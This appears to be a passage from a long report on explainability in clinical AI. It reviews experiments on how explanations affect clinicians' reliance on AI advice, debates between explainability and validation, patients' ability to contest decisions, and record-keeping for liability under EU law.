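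Limited data often allow a large set of different models with nearly the same accuracy, which researchers call the Rashomon set. Rudin hypothesizes that a large set probably contains a simple model, which would partly explain why accurate interpretable models exist. She also regards the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them.

One scorecard could refuse a patient a treatment because of her age, while an equally accurate one based on kidney function would have approved it. The reason she receives would accurately describe how the model reached its result, but it wouldn't explain why the hospital chose that model. An insurer could even choose the model whose reasons sound best in a refusal letter. To contest that choice, she would need a record of the alternatives the insurer considered.

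### Clear models and missed mistakes

People may also fail to notice a mistake in a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to help estimate New York apartment prices. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some participants could see its weights while others had a black box.

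Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-input black box followed theirs. Most would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants.

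The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between clear and black-box models essentially disappeared. People with clear models also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

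The participants were members of the public with no professional training in pricing property, so the size of the effect may be quite different for nurses and doctors. The result doesn't conflict with the asthma story, because the pneumonia researchers were looking for faults, could ask doctors about anything odd, and had until the next meeting to think about it. A nurse reading a sepsis scorecard during a busy shift is in a situation more like the participants'. She might check that the points add up but overlook the dialysis catheter. A line on the screen that says "not tested in dialysis patients" could help her more than the weights.

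## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

In most experiments that gave clinicians AI advice with and without explanations, the advice changed decisions considerably, but the explanations added little and seldom helped clinicians notice that the advice was wrong. The usual argument for showing explanations is that they help clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the FDA's criterion on independent review both depend partly on explanations doing this.

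### Appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a doctor can distrust a tool and still do what it recommends. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, notes that they still confuse how much people rely on AI with whether they rely on it appropriately. Appropriate reliance, as *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines it, is the ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A clinician can fail at either, so measuring it takes two error rates:

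over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

A useful explanation lowers at least one of these rates without raising the other. If an explanation merely makes the tool more convincing, under-reliance falls but over-reliance rises, and the effect on accuracy depends on how often the tool is right. Take an invented doctor who answers yes-or-no questions with a tool's help:

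| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 15% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Her accuracy if the tool is right 90% of the time | 80.5% | 87.5% |
| Her accuracy if the tool is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 57.5% |

If explanations make a doctor more likely to follow a tool's advice, they improve her decisions when the tool is accurate and worsen them when it is not. A trial of an accurate tool could therefore find that explanations improve decisions even if they make doctors worse at catching errors. A single tool can also be right 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time for dialysis patients, and the explanations would then lead to worse decisions for those patients.

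Clinicians often follow bad advice from AI, and they also often ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

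### The experiment with biased models

The best-known test of explanations is an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

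In three of the six AI cases, the model was a standard one. In the other three, the researchers had deliberately biased it for one of the diagnoses. The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases, of which each clinician met one:

- The model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.
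- It always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It always rated COPD as highly likely when a filter had altered the X-ray.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and the other 231 to see only the prediction. They intended the heat maps to reveal the biases. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map highlights signs of age such as bone density, rather than the lungs, in a patient without pneumonia.

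Without AI, the clinicians made the right call 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps slightly increased the benefit of the standard model. With the biased model, they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

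Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the maps obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. This makes the result more damaging for explanations, because faults will rarely be so clear in the maps clinicians see in hospitals, and those maps may not match the model at all. However, the clinicians were answering a web survey and were younger than average. Radiologists might also have understood the maps better than the generalists in this study.

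### Separating the explanation from the advice

Prescribing is harder to study than diagnosis because there is often no agreed right answer. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much advice changed doctors' decisions. Eighty-six intensive care doctors each chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

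The AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition. Those who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. A hospital that asks its staff whether they like a tool's explanations may therefore learn little about how the explanations affect treatment.

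A biopsy can check a diagnosis of skin cancer, so clinicians' accuracy can be measured. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a tool that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms, such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and marks where it found these features. 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the tool's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further improvement.

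The explanation had a much clearer effect on the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by 12%, and their trust in the tool, which rose by 18%. They also agreed with the tool slightly more often. When it was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, although this difference could be due to chance. A vendor could easily present greater trust as a success, but it is a poor result for patients if accuracy doesn't improve too.

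The form of an explanation can matter too. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, most of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw boxes around the features behind the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Nobody received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can only compare the two kinds:

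| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 20 seconds | 24 seconds |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right and made no reliable difference when it was wrong. Physicians who saw boxes followed the advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpreted as trust without verification. The physicians did not seem to notice this effect, since they rated their own confidence and the advice's usefulness similarly for both kinds of explanation.

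### Trials from 2025 and 2026

A second melanoma study had a better result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists with an improved version of the tool, which showed only its highest-confidence explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the tool's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when the explanation was added. But the dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, always with the explanation second, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the images again.

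Other studies of medical images are similarly divided. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans under three conditions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays:

| Task | No AI | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
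|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Lung lesions | not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Explanations made a significant difference only in the last two. In the lung study, both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the diseased lungs, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with explanations and 68% without, a difference that would spare some patients unnecessary tests.

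No meta-analysis appears to have pooled these results, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, counted them. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect, and two found that they worsened it. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones. The imaging review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, at low risk of bias.

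The effect of explanations also varies widely between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, in the form of similar images from the training data, but the further drop was not significant. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made less accurate estimates with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand predicted who would benefit.

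Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance directly, by checking whether clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was better than theirs and ignored it when it was worse. Clinicians did this 66% of the time without explanations and 69% with them, again not a significant change. With explanations, they under-relied more than twice as often as they over-relied. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

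### Advice from language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The output was a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

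Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's other results give this conclusion only limited support. The step-by-step advice was more accurate, with 80% of diagnoses correct compared with 75% for the plain answers. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which all the versions were equally right or wrong, though this also removed cases where it could have made a difference. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with plain answers, so the reasoning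 did not noticeably reduce over-reliance. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time.

Doctors can also gain little from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access could ask the model for as many explanations as they liked, but they still missed most of the benefit of its better answers.

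### Why explanations rarely expose wrong advice

People may assume a tool is competent simply because it gives an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-clinical experiment in which explanations made people follow advice more, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. Spitzer and colleagues likewise found that radiologists were about as likely to follow GPT-4's diagnosis when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

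Clinicians who do read explanations may be persuaded by them for the wrong reason. In the first melanoma study, clinicians trusted the tool slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own. Several of the intensive care doctors commented that the inputs listed for them did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor who judges explanations by whether they fit what she already knows can dismiss a real pattern she hasn't seen before, or accept a wrong answer that comes with textbook reasons.

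Checking an explanation carefully also takes time and effort. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* attributes much over-reliance to people using rules of thumb instead of analysing what they see. The clinicians estimating foetal age spent only 2.4 seconds longer per image on average when they had explanations, which is hardly enough time to compare several pictures properly.

But lack of time can't be the whole reason. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with no time pressure. The AI screen showed recommended doses and four kinds of explanation. The physicians looked at the screen about 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The study was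 too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

Even an accurate explanation may also not alert the reader to a model's mistake. Suppose a model mistakes a tumour for pneumonia. A faithful heat map would highlight the shadow on the lung, as it would if the shadow were pneumonia, and a doctor who hadn't thought of a tumour would see nothing odd. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, which observed radiologists using AI to stage cancer, found a related limit in one type of explanation, which let them check whether individual lesions were real but not evaluate how the system had classified the cancer as a whole.

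Clinicians find it even harder to notice what a model leaves out. If the sepsis model in Nevada had no input for dialysis, the nurse could not have learned about the catheter from a list of the model's most important inputs. He noticed it by looking at the patient, which he might not have done if he had been reading an explanation on the screen.

### Designs that did better

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce over-reliance on AI into two groups. One tries to help people understand the AI and how reliable it is, through explanations or statements of certainty. The other gets people to consider the evidence for themselves, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's advice.

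Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation has promising but incomplete support. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 physicians in the simulated ward experiment. Each physician examined a mannequin, read the chart and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation, then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so over-reliance was 17% and under-reliance 29%.

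This result is far better than those with wrong advice on mammograms and chest X-rays, but the comparison overstates the benefit of having physicians choose a dose before seeing the advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, the researchers had told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively, and no group saw the advice first. The apartment-price experiments provide better evidence, although the participants were not clinicians. People with clear models corrected mistakes better when they had to make their own estimates first. Similarly, a doctor who has written down a dose has something to compare the advice with. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians looked at the image before the advice appeared but did not have to commit to a diagnosis, and wrong advice still misled most of them.

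Making people decide first also has a drawback. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* notes that designs which force users to think reduce usability whenever they help. A hospital could reasonably require a first judgement for a biopsy result but not for every alert on a busy ward, where staff would probably start entering whatever gets them to the next screen fastest.

Statements of certainty have worked less well. The first melanoma tool marked some predictions as uncertain, but clinicians trusted these as much as the confident ones, and their confidence in their own diagnoses fell only slightly. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologist physicians only if the tool's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was not high. These results are a reason to test displays of certainty with the staff who will use them.

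Showing clinicians fewer explanations may help. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the long list of explanations in their first study, which included ones the tool was unsure about, could have confused clinicians, and that the single explanation in their second study was more likely to be correct. They also changed several other things between the studies, including the tool's accuracy, so they can't be sure that showing fewer explanations caused the difference in results.

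Easy access to a colleague could matter more than any change to what the screen shows. Physicians in the simulated ward could ask for a senior opinion, and they either refused or escalated 92% of the unsafe recommendations. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones, so they ended up about as safe. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also get training in AI or use the models as part of a collaborative process.

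*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure not only people's confidence and trust but also whether they recover from the AI's errors.

### From vignettes to wards

Most of these experiments used written cases or images on a computer, so participants couldn't examine the patient or wait to see whether treatment worked, and a wrong answer could harm no one. Clinicians on a ward have more ways to discover that advice is wrong, but interruptions, alarms and protocols can make them act on it anyway. It's therefore unclear whether over-reliance would be higher or lower there than in the experiments.

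The mix of cases in these studies also differs from that in practice. The advice was wrong in a quarter of the chest X-ray cases and a third of those in the simulated ward. A good clinical tool should be wrong less often, which reduces the total harm but may make its errors harder to catch, because staff get used to it being right. In the second melanoma study, half the lesions were cancerous, whereas most of those a dermatologist sees in practice are clearly benign. A small gain in accuracy on difficult lesions may therefore make little difference in an ordinary clinic.

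Evidence from real care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers took as evidence that doctors were not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, even when it was right.

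To tell these possibilities apart on a ward, a hospital would have to record the clinician's judgement before the advice, the tool's recommendation, what the clinician then did and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. It could then compare both error rates among its own staff with explanations switched on and off.

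## Explanation compared with other means of accountability in medicine

Several well-known critics of explainability requirements want regulators to test medical AI more thoroughly instead of requiring it to be explainable. They argue that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain, that post-hoc explanations don't provide real understanding, and that validation protects patients more directly. Each of these claims is partly right, but how much it matters depends on what the explanation is for.

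### Treatments that nobody could explain

*"Just" accuracy?* summarises a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London that physicians can't always say how or why a treatment works, and that this harms neither their practice nor their patients. London therefore cares most about accuracy that evidence has confirmed. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials proved them wrong.

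London sees the asthma story as a lesson about testing. The pneumonia model was right about patients who received the usual care, but nobody had tested it for deciding who needed that care. This is fair, but someone still has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in that project a readable rule alerted the doctors.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues against London that even a reliable black box erodes care if physicians can't explain their decisions to patients. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose accuracy the physician can independently confirm. This restriction seems too strict, because it would usually rule out a tool that finds tumours no radiologist can see.

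The comparison with lithium has a more serious weakness. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain the mechanism, but she can tell the patient how people in trials fared and which side effects to watch for. Few AI devices have evidence like that, so the analogy supports using only those black boxes that have passed similar tests.

### Consent and professional duty

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) base their defence of explainability on what doctors owe patients. A patient who consents to an MRI scan doesn't need every technical detail, but she has to know the core principles and the risks. They think the same applies to decision support, and that a physician should at least be able to say what the tool takes in, what it produces and how it learned. They also want patients to know whether a tool is designed to serve their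 goals. A tool designed to maximize survival may suit a patient badly if she cares more about relief from suffering.

Most of this is transparency in the broad sense. A doctor could explain it with a one-page sheet like Duke's, as long as the sheet stated what the tool optimises for. The doctor wouldn't need a reason for each output.

The argument from professional duty does require such reasons. Amann and colleagues fear that doctors who can't assess a tool's advice will follow it to avoid blame. Gerdes (2025) describes a "double paternalism" in which the physician follows a tool she doesn't understand and the patient follows the physician. But whether explanations prevent this is an empirical question, and in most trials they did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. *To explain or not to explain?*, which Amann later co-wrote, accepts that explainability can mislead in medicine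 and isn't always necessary.

### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made the second argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They argue that because post-hoc reasons aren't necessarily the ones the model used, users wrongly believe they understand the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding".

Babic and colleagues think explanations of black-box models can even get in the way of accountability. After a mistake, an investigator would examine only an approximation of the function that drove the decision. If the product combined several black boxes, she would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. Strictly requiring explanations could also keep some of the most accurate models off the market, especially for images and genetic data, because no simple function approximates them well. They don't make these criticisms of interpretable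 models.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they are still useful. Scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are strictly false, and human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them. Hatherley and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can give doctors a "functional understanding" of a model, such as the ability to predict how its output would change with different inputs.

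This is a good defence of counterfactual explanations, which describe such a change and are easy to check. It is a weaker defence of SHAP, which did little better than guessing at such predictions in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. The comparison with human experts is also incomplete, because a doctor can question a colleague about her reasons and hold her to them in the next case.

### Good averages and unusual patients

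Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the third argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubt that current methods can create trust, transparency or fairness in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as "a more direct means" to these goals, and caution against requiring explainability.

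The obvious reply is that validation describes groups. Amann and colleagues point out that even a fully validated tool makes random errors, and makes systematic ones for patients unlike those in its training data. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are on dialysis. The tool is right for 95% of the others but only half of the dialysis patients:

overall accuracy = (9,800 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.50) / 10,000 = 94.1%

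A committee that saw only the total would have no reason to worry, and a doctor treating a dialysis patient would be badly misinformed.

In this case, the best remedy is more validation. If the vendor had reported results for dialysis patients separately, the doctor would have known not to rely on the tool. But some groups have too few patients for a precise estimate. If only 40 dialysis patients in the test had sepsis and the tool caught 24 of them, its sensitivity for that group would be 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. For someone with three rare conditions, there may be no comparable patients.

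An explanation might then show that the tool relied on something irrelevant to her. Amann and colleagues concede that explanations will mostly help with systematic errors, since random errors are much harder to identify.

### Scarce treatments

The two sides largely agree about rationing. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that allocates scarce dialysis machines by predicting kidney damage. They recommend an interpretable model for this, even if it is less accurate, because people should know in advance how the choice will be made. *"Just" accuracy?* also holds that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI allocates medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes a similar problem in disputes about ending treatment, which often arise because it is unclear whether the main reason is futility or a shortage of resources.

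*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people deserve a justification, meaning the reasons that count in a decision's favour, rather than an explanation of what produced it. An appeal court examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what privately moved the judge. Similarly, a patient who is low on a kidney waiting list should hear why that position is fair, given his need, his chances of a successful transplant and the claims of other patients. SHAP can't show this because it only estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output.

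One example meant to show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust is a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm that lowers a patient's chances of treatment if he drives a red sports car. But the example also supports explanation, because patients can object to the rule only if someone discovers it. A justification written afterwards could cite need and survival, leave out the car, and sound reasonable. Comparing outcomes across many patients might eventually reveal the rule. Rationing therefore requires an explanation of the actual criteria, and the people who chose those criteria also have to justify them.

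### Finding systematic faults

Explanation methods have a better record with developers and auditors than at the bedside. In 2021, for example, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined Covid-19 networks that relied on text markers, image edges and shoulder positions. The networks did extremely well on X-rays from the sources used in training and much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers used saliency maps and a second kind of network that altered X-rays to look more or less like Covid-19 cases. They then tested the suspicious features by editing images, for example by swapping text markers, and checking whether the scores changed.

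DeGrave, Lee and colleagues later audited five classifiers of skin images. They altered each photograph so that a classifier would rate it as more or less likely to show cancer, and dermatologists described what had changed. The classifiers used some features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion, and some irrelevant ones, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

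Amann and colleagues describe an earlier model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays. It had actually learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for intensive care patients, and its performance fell sharply outside Mount Sinai. They argue that explanation methods let developers catch such faults before clinical validation, which saves time and money.

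In both X-ray cases, testing on outside data was enough to reveal a problem, and the explanations helped find the cause. But outside tests can miss a shortcut that also works at other hospitals. If most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that relies on recognising portable X-rays will look accurate at all of them. A heat map that highlights the edge of the image would at least give an auditor something to investigate.

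Other faults don't show up in explanations. Amann and colleagues cite an algorithm that discriminated against Black patients as a reason for explainability. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem in 2019 by comparing patients with the same risk score and finding that the Black patients were sicker. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) report that correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Race wasn't an input, so a list of the most important inputs would not have included it.

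Explanations are helpful for finding faults but not strictly necessary. The critics mostly accept this use. Babic and colleagues consider post-hoc methods useful to researchers who want hypotheses to test, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi wants explanations to help people audit and monitor models.

### Contesting one decision

Ploug and Holm start from a patient who believes that her diagnosis is wrong, and work out what she would need to know to challenge it effectively. They arrive at thirteen items:

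| What she might contest | What she would need to know |
|---|---|
| Use of her data | What types of data the system used; where they came from |
| Bias | What data the developers trained it on; who labelled them; which biases someone tested for |
| Performance | How accurate it is; how anyone measured this; the key inputs behind the diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a new decision |
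| Division of work | What the AI did; what staff did; who is responsible |

Of the thirteen items, only the key inputs clearly require a feature attribution or a similar method. A counterfactual could also help describe what would lead to a new decision. The hospital could take nearly everything else from its own records, the vendor's documentation and the model's output. Ploug and Holm don't expect doctors to recite all thirteen items to every patient, but they think doctors should always disclose that they used AI advice.

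In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm consider why patients ask for explanations. Some want to know how certain a diagnosis is, some are surprised by it, and some suspect that something has gone wrong. A surprised patient may ask why she has this disease when her neighbour, with the same symptoms, has another. Ploug and Holm think current explanation methods rarely answer such questions. They somewhat understate what these methods can do, since LIME and SHAP explain single outputs and a counterfactual can compare two outcomes. But a patient often needs to hear about the doctor's reasoning as well as the model's.

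Research with patients broadly supports this. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients were less concerned about accuracy than about how the systems worked, who was responsible for them and where the data came from. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to dispute or correct a recommendation. They were also uncomfortable relying on recommendations whose rationale they couldn't evaluate.

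How much a patient gains from reasons depends on the mistake:

| What went wrong | Reasons for the output | Access to the input data | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's test result is in her file | Helps if the result is among the reasons | Shows the error directly | May repeat the error if it uses the same file |
| The file omits her kidney disease | Rarely helps | Helps if she knows that it matters | Likely to help if the doctor examines her |
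| The file is correct but the model misjudges it | Sometimes helps | Doesn't help | Usually the best option |

Access to the data is easy to provide and should come first, because a second doctor who works from a faulty file may reach the same wrong conclusion. The second opinion also has to be independent, because a doctor who sees the AI's answer before examining the patient may be persuaded by it. Asking the AI again does not replace a second opinion. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten language models in which the question "Are you sure?" made their diagnoses less accurate overall.

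Patients seem to want a human check on AI diagnoses. In a survey reported in *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 91% wanted a radiologist to take a second look after a computer's diagnosis. Holm (2024) lists a second opinion among the rights that patients need, along with a right to refuse AI involvement. EU data protection law may not entitle them to a second opinion. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that Article 22(3) lets a patient express her point of view about an automated decision but obliges nobody to act on it.

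A patient can contest a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it, though they help, because another doctor or a biopsy can show that it was wrong. But whether it was correct to refuse an insurance claim or place a patient low on a waiting list depends on the criteria, so the patient can't argue against the decision without knowing which criteria she failed to meet.

### Showing that a tool works

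Medical AI tools can be tested without an explanation of their outputs. External validation revealed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model in this way. A trial compares patients whose doctors have the tool with patients whose doctors don't, so it can show that an accurate tool helps nobody, for instance because its alerts contain only information doctors already have.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to require well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk medical AI devices. They compare medical AI with prescription drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because the FDA and other experts have examined it. This trust makes sense only if the examination was thorough, and most AI devices have reached the US market without clinical trials.

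Even a good trial's results can go out of date. A hospital may buy a new scanner, change its treatment protocols or begin to see different patients, so it has to keep measuring the tool's performance. This is hard because the tool affects what happens to patients. If an alert correctly predicts sepsis and a doctor treats the patient early enough to prevent it, the records show an alert without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. A tool that helps prevent more cases may therefore appear less accurate. A silent trial before launch avoids this problem, because staff can't act on scores they don't see, but it won't reveal what changes in later years.

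If monitoring shows a decline, attributions can help staff find the cause. For example, a sudden rise in lactate's share of the scores might lead them to discover that the laboratory had changed its units.

Hospitals also need to know whether they can believe the vendor's evidence. Theunissen and Browning propose "institutional explanations" in *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022). According to Hatherley and colleagues, these explain, among other things, why the developers made their design choices, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with the staff who would use the system. Such explanations are a sensible addition to test results but can't replace them, because a vendor can write an impressive account of its own diligence.

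### Assigning liability

When a patient is harmed, a court needs to know what happened before it can consider why. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the degree to which every decision is traceable to a specific version of the model. This is much narrower than Bovens's definition, which also requires someone to answer for the decision, but a court can't do much without that traceability. If the vendor has updated a sepsis model since the patient was treated, running the current version doesn't show what score her doctor saw.

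A useful record would therefore contain:

- the version of the model and its settings, including the alert threshold
- the input data exactly as the model received them, with any later corrections stored separately
- the output and exactly what appeared on the screen
- who saw it, when, and what they did next

An expert can also use this record to test causation. Suppose the model received another patient's lactate result and gave no alert. The expert can run the stored version again with the correct result. If it still gives no alert, the mix-up made no difference to the model's output. This counterfactual explanation is far more useful to a court than a list of important inputs, but nobody can produce it if the vendor has deleted the old version.

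The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses the patient's lack of access to such evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Under Article 9, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

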